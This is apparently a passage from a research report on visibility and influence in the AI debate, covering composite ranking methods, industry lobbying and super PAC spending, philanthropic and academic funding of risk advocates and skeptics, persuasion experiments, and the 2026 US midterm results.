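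The last column takes the logarithm of each number before dividing, so every tenfold increase counts the same. Growing from 100,000 followers to a million adds as much as growing from one million to ten million. This reduces the advantage of a single very large number and favors people who do fairly well on every measure. The whole order reverses, with the risk advocate moving from last to first.

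Logarithms are often a sensible choice for follower counts, but they can introduce an error by making scores depend on the unit of measurement. If the researcher records followers in thousands, the skeptic's logarithm falls from 5 to 2 and the booster's from 7 to 4. The skeptic's score drops to 75.0, below the booster's 83.3, even though their follower counts are the same as before. Subtracting the lowest logarithm on the list before dividing by the range solves this problem, but makes every score depend on the person with the fewest followers.

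Adding a celebrity to the list can also change the order. If someone with 200 million followers and 1,000 articles joins, then with equal weights and no logarithms, the booster's score falls from 55.0 to 7.5, while the skeptic's falls only from 50.5 to about 50. The booster drops behind both the skeptic and the risk advocate because everyone else's following is now tiny compared with the newcomer's.

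A composite score is worth making when someone has to make a single choice and can justify the weights in advance. For example, a researcher who can study only 20 people in depth might use one to pick them. A composite score is a poor way to determine which camp gets more attention, because the weights may decide the answer and people in different camps will prefer different weights.

Anyone who publishes a score should also publish the original figures with their dates, the weights and the reasons for them, the exact formula, and how they handled missing data. They should also say who paid for the ranking and show the results under several other reasonable sets of weights. If the person or camp in first place keeps changing from one set of weights to another, the separate measures are more informative than the ranking.

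## The money behind each camp

Money can buy visibility directly, as when a political committee pays for a television ad, or indirectly, as when a foundation pays the salary of a researcher whom reporters later quote. Many of the best-known boosters run or finance companies, which can afford lobbyists, advertising and press offices. Philanthropists fund many organizations that warn about catastrophe. Most skeptics rely on university salaries, books, newsletter subscriptions and fairly small grants. This pattern has big exceptions, and the totals people quote often cover different periods or include the same dollars twice.

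### What the records show

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US lobbying reports (quarterly) | A company's spending on lobbying federal officials, and the issues | Advertising, press work, state lobbying |
| Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings | Donors to political committees, and whom the committees paid | The people behind a nonprofit that donates |
| Nonprofit tax returns | Income, spending, top salaries, grants made | Usually the donors' names, and anything recent |
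| Foundations' grant databases | Recipient, amount, date, purpose | Grants the foundation chooses not to list |
| Companies' own statements | Gifts the company wants to announce | Everything else |

None of these records shows what a company's press office costs. A listed company may report its advertising spending as one sum for all its products, so outsiders can't tell how much Microsoft spends on ads for AI and how much on ads for Xbox. Speaking fees and newsletter income are private unless the speaker or writer discloses them.

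The two kinds of American organization that matter most here are super PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but has to name its donors. A 501(c)(4) can campaign on issues, and to some extent in elections, without naming them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) uses the common term "dark money" for groups that spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from. If such a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing lists the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's own donors.

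Spending can also be hard to trace. Birnbaum (2026) reported in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* that the Campaign Legal Center had accused two AI super PACs of sending over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence. If the complaint is right, outsiders can't tell how much of that money bought airtime and how much went to consultants.

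### Company lobbying

OpenAI and Anthropic are quickly increasing their spending on lobbying but still spend less than the largest technology companies. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report, gives these figures for federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

| Company | January–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Similar to previous years |
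| Microsoft | About $5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the same quarter and about $37 million since the start of 2024. The $37 million covers eleven quarters, so it is not comparable with Meta's third-quarter figure. In the third quarter, the three companies together spent about 27% more than Meta.

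POGO's figures also don't fit the other reports. POGO says the three companies' spending rose 23% from the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. But Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic spent $3.17 million between them that quarter, and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. Since Anthropic spent just under $2 million, the three cannot have spent more than about $5.2 million. POGO may have counted some fees twice by adding the reports of outside lobbying firms, since a company normally includes those firms' fees in its own report.

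Broader totals are less useful for this debate. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives a first-quarter total of $20 million for 11 companies and their trade associations, but some of these are social media companies with interests in Washington besides AI.

Lobbying money mostly pays for private meetings, so it is a poor measure of how often the public hears from a company. It also doesn't show which camp a company belongs to. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on AI safety standards and export controls, among other issues. POGO notes that some companies favor more oversight, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told it that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The election spending is clearer evidence against his claim.

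### Political committees in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs dominated AI spending in the midterms. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors. It wants a single federal law that would override stricter state laws. Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*), and says it supports tighter rules. Both networks have separate committees for Democrats and Republicans.

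Groups that want more AI regulation outspent the industry's side by about 60%. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a tracker run by the publication Transformer to total spending by super PACs concerned with AI up to November 6. Of the $72.3 million spent, $44.4 million came from groups that want more regulation and $27.9 million from the industry's side.

The size of the lead depends on which count is used. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a database run by the writer Molly White, showed $37.6 million for that network alone in early December. Using this figure for the industry's side would cut the lead to 18%. The sources differ even on a single candidate, Darline Graham, who ran for the Senate in South Carolina. Gage reports $3.2 million in support of Graham based on the FEC record and $4.8 million based on press reports, while Citation Needed lists $5.2 million. The tracker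 may have been missing late purchases when Gage used it.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent $250 million together, including $170 million from crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. This is close to the $82 million total from adding Citation Needed's figure for Leading the Future to Gage's figure for the other side. But White's total probably draws on the same database, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

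| Count | Groups covered | Up to | Raised | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation Needed | Leading the Future network | Early Dec. 2026 | $80.8 million | $37.6 million |
| Citation Needed | Public First network | Late Oct. 2026 | $12.9 million | $23.3 million |
| Gage | Industry side | Nov. 6, 2026 | Not given | $27.9 million |
| Gage | All groups favoring regulation | Nov. 6, 2026 | Not given | $44.4 million |

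The $80.8 million is probably about $5 million too high. Think Big, the network's committee for Democrats, took in $5.5 million in late 2025, but $5 million of that was a transfer from Leading the Future, according to the news site NOTUS. Citation Needed seems to count the transfer twice, once for each committee, although it leaves out a similar transfer to the Republican committee. Without the transfer, the network raised about $75.9 million. Four people gave $75 million of that. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together.

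The same problem affects spending. Leading the Future (2026) reported to the FEC that it began the year with $39.3 million, took in $25.2 million by the end of March and paid out $13.4 million. Such payments can include transfers to other committees. In the second quarter it gave $10 million each to its two main affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A researcher who added up every committee's payments would count that money twice, once when it left the parent committee and again when an affiliate bought an ad. "Independent expenditures", the FEC's category for ads and other messages for or against a candidate, are a better measure, and both of Citation Needed's spending totals use them. These messages may not mention AI, since a committee can attack a candidate over any issue.

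Public First appears to have spent $10 million more than it raised. This is probably because committees have to report large ad purchases within a day or two, but name their donors in periodic reports. The latest dated donation in Citation Needed's *Public First* is from June 22, while the spending runs into October. Someone who looked up the network shortly before the election could see the ads but not who had paid for many of them.

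Announced totals are much larger than those in filings. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised over $140 million, almost twice what the super PACs had disclosed. The rest may have been pledges, or money held by the network's nonprofit, Build American AI. Pledges can fall through. Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) reported that Brockman later withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

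On the other side, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the nonprofit behind the Public First committees claimed that total in June. The nonprofit has not published a list of its donors. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that a spokesperson did not answer when asked whether an earlier figure of nearly $50 million referred to the nonprofit or to its committees. Because the $80 million is the nonprofit's own announcement, its closeness to the $75.9 million disclosed in Leading the Future's filings does not show that the two networks are equally funded.

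Much of the spending also went to a few races, so voters in most of the country would have seen few of the ads. Public First spent $13.2 million, more than half of its total, supporting Alex Bores, a state assembly member who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. Other groups' spending brought the pro-Bores total to $19 million, according to Fortune (2026).

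Some of the largest totals combine money from both camps. The Campaign Legal Center counts over $180 million from AI companies and "key individuals", a group that includes both Anthropic and Leading the Future's donors. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) covers 17 committees that had raised over $237 million by June 12 but had spent only $54 million. The unspent money had not yet made anyone more visible. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, lists a dormant Meta committee with $45 million.

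Not all the money on the regulation side comes from risk advocates, either. Curi's mid-October total of $48 million for "AI safety groups and individual donors" includes Guardrails Alliance, which had raised $11.7 million. Gage classifies that group as populist because it is mainly concerned with who controls AI, and lists two teachers' and professors' unions among its backers. The faction in Gage's guide closest to the skeptics, "AI Ethics", spent nothing on the elections.

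### Grants for work on AI risk

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Between 2014 and the name change, it directed more than $4 billion to all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. To estimate its yearly spending on AI, a researcher has to add up the AI grants in its database and should spread each grant over the years it covers. A three-year grant of $9 million counts as $3 million a year, even if the database lists all of it under the first year.

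The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, received more than half a billion dollars in a single cryptocurrency donation in 2021, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. The donor was Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of Ethereum. FLI can spread this money over many years, so comparing the whole gift with one year of a company's lobbying would greatly exaggerate its spending.

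For public visibility, a grant's purpose matters as much as its size. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that it expected to spend about $40 million on one round of grants for technical research. That money pays for staff, computing and experiments, and most of the resulting papers will never reach a general audience. Open Philanthropy has also supported fellowships that place technology experts in congressional offices, where they may influence lawmakers without the public hearing of them.

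Grants for journalism and video buy visibility more directly. Coefficient Giving funds the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in newsrooms, and has funded the popular YouTube channel Kurzgesagt. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, whose tracker is one of the main sources on AI money in politics. The tracker's figures come from public filings, so anyone can check them, but readers should know that Coefficient Giving funds its publisher.

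General support grants are the hardest to classify because the same employee may write technical papers and record podcasts. Suppose a foundation gives $60 million for research, $10 million for journalism and video, and $30 million in general support. It spent between 10% and 40% of its money on public messages, depending on how grantees used the general support. A researcher should report that range instead of calling all $100 million "doomer publicity".

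### What pays the skeptics

Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan are professors, so universities pay for much of the time they spend studying AI, and that spending doesn't appear in grants databases. Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, started in December 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Open Society. Ford and MacArthur have also funded the AI Now Institute. These grants pay largely for staff and research.

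Searching tax records for DAIR by name would also have missed its early income. DAIR began under a fiscal sponsor, a larger nonprofit that handles money for many projects and files one return for all of them.

Critics of the industry may soon receive larger sums. In October 2025, ten foundations, again including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, an average of $100 million a year. But the program covers democracy, education, work, culture and security, and many of its grantees will not be skeptics in the sense used here.

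Independent writers work with much less money. A hypothetical newsletter with 2,500 subscribers paying $80 a year would bring in $200,000 a year before fees. At that rate, the writer would need more than 60 years to earn $12.5 million, the size of each of Andreessen's two donations to Leading the Future.

Some skeptics have business interests too. Gary Marcus sold an AI company to Uber in 2016 and later co-founded a robotics company. Ed Zitron owns a public relations firm whose clients have included AI companies. Yann LeCun doubts large language models, and his own company is developing an alternative to them. These interests don't make the skeptics' arguments wrong, but a researcher who records the interests of boosters and risk advocates should record these as well.

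### Why funding doesn't identify a camp

The clearest mismatch is Anthropic, which sells AI and is also the largest known donor to Public First Action. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it was giving the group another $20 million, for a total of $40 million, partly to make the issue more visible, or "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate". In the same statement, Anthropic supports export controls on chips and measures against "distillation", in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. Those policies would help Anthropic's business whether or not AI is dangerous.

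Anthropic says that recipients cannot use its donations to influence elections, but journalists have often overlooked this condition. Fortune, for instance, wrote that "two AI companies" had spent $27 million on the Manhattan race. The spenders were political committees, and their known donors include executives and employees who gave their own money. Transformer lists Anthropic's $40 million separately from its employees' donations, which include $3.15 million to the main Public First committee. Still, the condition matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's educational work, the group can save other donors' money for elections.

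Sorting donations by employer can put one company on both sides. OpenAI's president is among the biggest donors to Leading the Future, but Curi names an OpenAI researcher among the donors to candidates who favor regulation. Public First Action says that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X have also donated to it, according to a CNBC report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. According to the same report, both networks support some safeguards, and they overlap on protecting children online.

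The philanthropists also have ties to the industry. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major funder of risk work, were early investors in Anthropic. A table that separates "industry money" from "safety money" would have to list some people under both.

### Did philanthropy manufacture the fear of extinction?

Freethink's essay argues that Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, are responsible for the growth of hundreds of organizations devoted to AI's existential risks. According to the essay, the effective altruism movement and the overlapping "rationality" community financed and promoted the existential-risk story, and reporters repeated it without saying who was behind it. It says journalists should ask who funds the work of anyone who warns of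 these risks.

That request is reasonable, but the essay also gives an explanation that does not depend on grants. It quotes a *Guardian* writer who said that a piece on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one on the best cases. The *Financial Times*' most-read story one day was a warning about "God-like AI". If bad news attracts readers, editors have a reason to publish warnings whoever funded the research behind them.

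The timing also weakens the charge. FLI received its fortune in 2021, but extinction was still rare in the 2022 coverage that Vicsek and colleagues studied. FTX's collapse in November 2022 ended one of the three funders, but coverage of extinction rose sharply in the following months, after the release of ChatGPT. Funding could still have affected whose warnings journalists printed, because earlier grants may have prepared the people they called.

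Open Philanthropy has long said that it looks for problems that are important, neglected and possible to make progress on, which answers part of the charge. By that standard, it funded AI safety because it thought the danger was real and few others were paying for the work. This defends its motives, but it also means the money was supposed to increase activity in a small field. Risk advocates can also point to Geoffrey Hinton, who already had a long and famous career when he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

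### Do companies promote the fear to suit themselves?

The opposite charge is that the industry spreads the fear. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives draw attention to future catastrophes to avoid regulation of present harms. The essay, written for the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, includes a timeline that others can check. A 2016 US government document and a 2021 European Commission document did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, then praised the industry's voluntary rules in the United States. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

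Kayser-Bril concedes that a secret plan is unlikely, and thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked and kept using it. But ChatGPT came out between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech, and a simpler possible explanation is that it changed von der Leyen's mind about AI without any help from executives.

There is better evidence that at least one company wanted weaker rules while its chief executive called for regulation. In June 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems like its own from automatically counting as "high risk" under the AI Act. This private lobbying conflicted with the company's public statements, but it does not show that the warnings were insincere, since a company can fear future systems and still oppose requirements for its current ones.

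Another version of the charge predicts nearly the opposite. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would hurt smaller competitors. Dario Amodei replied that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California safety law the company had supported exempted smaller companies. Anthropic went further in its July statement, calling for governments to be able to block dangerous models, which would restrict Anthropic too. Critics can answer that large companies can bear such rules more easily than small ones.

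If Kayser-Bril is right, companies that warn of extinction will lobby against binding rules, whereas if Sacks is right, they will lobby for them. OpenAI's lobbying in Europe fits the first account, and Anthropic's donations are at least compatible with the second. Nvidia fits neither, because Jensen Huang dismisses the risk of extinction, so no single industry motive can explain all three companies. The industry also didn't invent the extinction argument, which Eliezer Yudkowsky was making long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Freethink quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, as saying that its ideas influenced the leaders of most big AI companies. If Habryka is right, some executives may have believed the warnings before they had AI products to sell.

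### Which came first, the money or the attention?

Some of the money clearly came in reaction to events. Public First began as a response to Leading the Future. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he started giving because of that network's early fundraising and campaigning. Public First Action's organizers also attribute their surge in donations to a backlash against the industry's super PACs. Donors and fundraisers have reasons to say they are reacting to an opponent, but the dates support their account. This applies to political money in 2026 and is little help in determining who paid for the warnings of 2023.

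A researcher could start by comparing monthly grant payments with the monthly number of articles about AI extinction risk. If funding creates attention, coverage should rise after the money arrives, and rise more where more of it went. Grants should grow after coverage does if funding follows attention. Dates alone can mislead, because the release of a new model may prompt both donations and articles, and a foundation may give money in anticipation of news that would have come anyway.

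Changes in funding that have nothing to do with AI are more informative. FTX failed because of its finances, so organizations that had depended on its grants can be used to test whether funding affects visibility. If their staff appeared in the news less often afterwards than the staff of similar groups with other funders, the grants had probably increased their visibility. Buterin's gift can be used to test the effect of gaining money, since its size depended more on cryptocurrency prices than on AI.

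Journalism fellowships would allow the most direct test, if the organizations that run them shared their applicant lists. A researcher would compare newsrooms that received a fellow with newsrooms that narrowly missed out, before and after the placement. If the grants created coverage, the newsrooms with fellows would publish more articles about extinction in total, whereas the total would hardly change if the fellows only wrote articles that a colleague would otherwise have written.

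The charge against companies requires different evidence. Researchers could check whether executives issue more warnings just before votes on present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, or after alarming results from new models. The first pattern would support Kayser-Bril, and the second would suggest that executives are responding to the technology. Internal messages would be more revealing, because they could show what executives told each other about the danger and the publicity. Lawsuits and legislative investigations sometimes make such messages public, as they did with the tobacco industry.

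## Testing whether visibility brings influence

Many prominent people in the AI debate were powerful before they were widely known. Reporters quote Sam Altman because he runs OpenAI, and he would still decide what the company builds if they stopped quoting him. Researchers can look in four places for evidence that visibility itself brings influence, but a positive result in any of them has another possible explanation.

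| Test | What a positive result could show | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Do people recognize and trust the speaker? | The speaker has an audience that might listen | Reporters picked someone who was already powerful or trusted |
| Do messages change beliefs in experiments? | The message can change minds, at least briefly | People give the answer they think the researcher wants |
| Do policy texts adopt the speaker's proposals? | Officials used the proposal | Officials already wanted the policy, or got it from someone else |
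| Do voters or investors act on the message? | The message changed behavior | Something else, such as an unpopular president, caused the result |

### Whom people recognize and trust

For its 2026 report, CARMA asked 6,300 people in 19 markets whom they trust when forming an opinion about AI. Academics were the most trusted and chief executives were among the least, according to Sanchis, although chief executives are the largest group of commentators in the coverage CARMA studied. Almost half of the respondents trusted journalists.

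Frequent exposure has not made chief executives the most trusted group, but people might trust them even less if they never appeared. People may also prefer academics on nearly every subject. Asking the same respondents whom they trust on medicine or the economy would show whether that preference is specific to AI.

The country samples that CARMA lists for the survey add up to 6,000, not 6,300. Most countries have 300 respondents, so the margin of error for each of those countries is about six percentage points. The results also can't rank the camps, because more than one camp includes academics.

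A poll about named people would be more useful, but some respondents claim to have heard of everyone. Pollsters usually correct for this by including an invented name. Suppose 30% say they have heard of Bengio and 12% say they have heard of a professor who does not exist. If 12% of the people who haven't heard of Bengio also say they have, his true recognition is (0.30 − 0.12) ÷ (1 − 0.12), or about 20%.

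Ranking people by trust can also give the opposite order from ranking them by recognition. Suppose 5% of the public knows a skeptic and 80% of those people trust the skeptic, while 70% knows an executive and 25% of those people trust the executive. Then 17.5% of the public trusts the executive and 4% trusts the skeptic, even though the skeptic is trusted by a much larger share of the people who know them. The people who know a little-known skeptic are probably readers who already agree, so the 80% would likely fall if the skeptic became famous.

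To find out whether exposure builds trust in someone, a pollster has to survey the same respondents before and after the exposure. The best people to ask about are those who become famous suddenly without holding any office, as Jacob Coxon did with his resignation post, because power they already had can't explain a change in trust.

### What attitude polls say about the camps

Polls on AI in general are easier to find, but they are hard to connect to anyone's visibility. CARMA asked people what they felt most strongly about AI. Trust came first with 33%, followed by excitement (29%) and fear and concern (20%). Trust was up from 28% in 2025. (Elsewhere the report gives a rise from 26% to 30%. Both versions are probably right, because 8% of respondents chose none of the feelings, and leaving them out turns 30% into 33%.)

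Over the same period, signs of trust in AI within media coverage fell from 35% to 26%. Public trust rose even as the news conveyed less of it, which counts against the idea that coverage drives opinion. Sanchis suggests in one place that everyday use of AI now matters more than headlines, and in another that companies' talk of AI as a "trusted partner" may be influencing people. Two years of figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

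Other groups have moved in the opposite direction. Sanchis cites a Gallup study in which the share of young Americans who felt hopeful about AI fell from 27% to 18% within a year, and the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a separate Gallup survey from May 2026 in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community.

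Only a few of these questions come close to a camp's message. In CARMA's survey, nearly six in ten agreed that many companies exaggerate their use of AI. That view is related to skepticism but concerns marketing more than what AI can do. When respondents were asked to select serious risks, 40% chose AI systems operating beyond meaningful human oversight, compared with 51% for cybercrime and 45% for job losses. Someone can worry about loss of oversight without having heard of any risk advocate or expecting it to cause deaths.

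### Do extinction warnings distract people?

Experiments avoid the problem of prior power because the researcher decides who sees which message. The best-known experiment in this debate tests the charge that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran it three times with a total of 10,800 people recruited through the online platform Prolific.

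Study 1 had 3,000 American participants in February 2024. Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June. In each study, one group saw five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, a second saw five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

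Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
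| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

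The headlines made extinction seem more plausible, but only by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, which is 7% of the distance between the lowest and highest answers. Most ratings of immediate harms also rose slightly, though they would be expected to fall if the headlines were distracting people from those harms. In every group of Study 3, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

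The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which just misses statistical significance. Study 3 did not reproduce it. Its published p-value implies a 95% range from about −0.18 to +0.40, so any real drop among its participants was probably small. Chance does not easily explain the gap between the two results. Study 2's participants were half British, and they each rated one randomly chosen statement per category instead of all of them. Either difference could explain the gap. Averaged with equal weight, the two studies show a drop of about 0.16 points on the ten-point scale, with a range that includes zero. This is strong evidence against a large distraction effect on individuals, but a small one remains possible.

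The experiment measured worry, but critics of the industry mostly complain that lawmakers, funders and editors spend their limited time on extinction. A survey of individuals can't test that. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to regulators' attention and research funding. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

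### Testing a skeptic's message

A similar experiment could test whether skeptics persuade anyone. It would need separate messages for at least two skeptical arguments: that AI is less capable than its makers claim, and that it will not earn back the money invested. People may accept the financial argument and reject the technical one, especially if they use AI at work. The control group should read about another technology, so that any difference between the groups comes from the argument and not from reading an article.

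To test visibility, the researcher would also vary the speaker. Some participants would see an argument under Gary Marcus's name, others under an unknown professor's, and others with no name. Hoes and Gilardi did not design their headlines to compare speakers, so their results don't show whether a famous person persuades better than an obscure one.

The sample has to be large because the effects are likely to be small. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.1, the researcher needs about 850 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.15 points. Testing whether a famous name increases a message's effect by 0.15 points requires about 1,700 people per group, because that comparison involves four groups, each with its own sampling error.

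Asking the same questions again two weeks later would show whether the effect lasts. Participants would also find it harder to guess what the researcher wants, particularly if the second survey covers several subjects. Some questions should have correct answers, such as whether AI has helped prove a major mathematical theorem, because a message can persuade people and still leave them with a less accurate picture of what AI can do.

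### Tracing a proposal into a law

A policy text can provide stronger evidence of influence than a poll, because lawmakers publish drafts with dates. The researcher records what a speaker proposed and when, then checks whether the proposal appears in later drafts but not in earlier ones. Only distinctive details are useful, such as an unusual definition or a numerical threshold, which may be traceable to one speaker. A general requirement that AI be safe can't be traced this way, because nearly everyone says AI should be safe.

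A match still doesn't prove influence, since officials often invite people who support what they already plan to do. Researchers can compare the speaker's proposals with similar ones from people the public has never heard of. If lawmakers adopt both about equally often, visibility probably isn't helping.

OpenAI's lobbying over the EU's AI Act is a good example of influence with little visibility. OpenAI had opposed earlier wording suggesting that general-purpose systems should automatically count as high risk, and the version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left that wording out. Hardly anyone outside the negotiations knew about OpenAI's part in this at the time. Google and Microsoft had pressed for similar changes, so the outcome may not have depended on OpenAI. But a count of quotations would include none of this lobbying, which probably affected the law more than most interviews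 do.

Gage describes a faction of this kind, called the pragmatists in Gage's account, who "shape bill text, not campaigns" and had no super PAC money in the midterms. They would rank near the bottom by number of appearances or by campaign spending.

Researchers could run the test from the start with the next US Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a law early in 2027 with tough safety standards, mandatory testing, and government approval for the most powerful models. That would go beyond the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. If such a law passes, several groups will claim credit. A researcher who saves those groups' proposals now, before drafting starts, can later check whose details ended up in the law.

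### What the midterms can show

The November 2026 midterms look like a direct contest between boosters and risk advocates, because both sides had well-funded campaign groups. Hashim wrote the day after the vote that the industry's groups had failed while the safety groups "won big". His publication, Transformer, has financial ties to the safety side, but others also thought the industry had done badly. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that groups favoring faster development struggled to turn spending into wins.

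The results look different when sorted by party. The table below covers the general-election candidates Gage names as backed by the two main networks, except those Leading the Future backed in safe seats.

| Network | Its Democrats who won | Its Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Public First (for stricter rules) | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Leading the Future (industry) | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Both | 5 of 5 | 1 of 8 |

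Party predicts these results much better than AI policy does. Public First's message did not win races for Republicans. In Florida's 25th district, the network supported the Republican, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by the industry's network, Leading the Future. Gage nevertheless writes that Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Hashim counts only one such race, for the Senate in South Carolina.

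Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats in the 2026 midterms. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports on a survey of voters in all 50 states, most of whom seemed exhausted and exasperated by Donald Trump. That is enough to explain why Republicans lost, whatever voters thought about AI.

The same problem affects the most impressive record of the election. Two groups that campaign against the industry's power saw all 11 of their targets lose. These were ten people, because both groups targeted Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and Gage says that the money and the Democratic wave are "hard to separate". The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and a Democratic wave can't explain his defeat. A study of what the spending achieved could start with his race.

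Win rates can also mislead because donors choose whom to support. A committee that backs 20 certain winners will have a perfect record without changing any votes. According to White, candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs won every safe race, but most of the money the PACs spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost. Those losses don't prove that the money had no effect, since a candidate who lost by two points might have lost by four without it.

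Primaries remove the effect of party. In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, Public First backed Alex Bores and heavily outspent Leading the Future, but Bores came second. Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future can say that it defeated Bores, and risk advocates can say that their cause won anyway, even if the advertising had no effect.

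### When visibility hurts

Attention sometimes helps the other side. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline." Graham lost despite having more support from the industry than any other candidate in a competitive general-election race. Earlier in the year, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed that the industry groups' fundraising and spending made AI a more visible issue for voters. According to Stan, Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

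The money may have caused the backlash, in which case the industry did influence the race, but in the opposite direction from what it intended. Andrews might also have won regardless of the nickname. Democrats unexpectedly won several states that night, including South Carolina, and the industry did not spend heavily in all of them.

### Did voters care about AI?

Polls after the election disagree widely on how much AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI was "the bottom option at one percent" in its poll. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) headlined the exit-poll result, while Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) led with the 1%.

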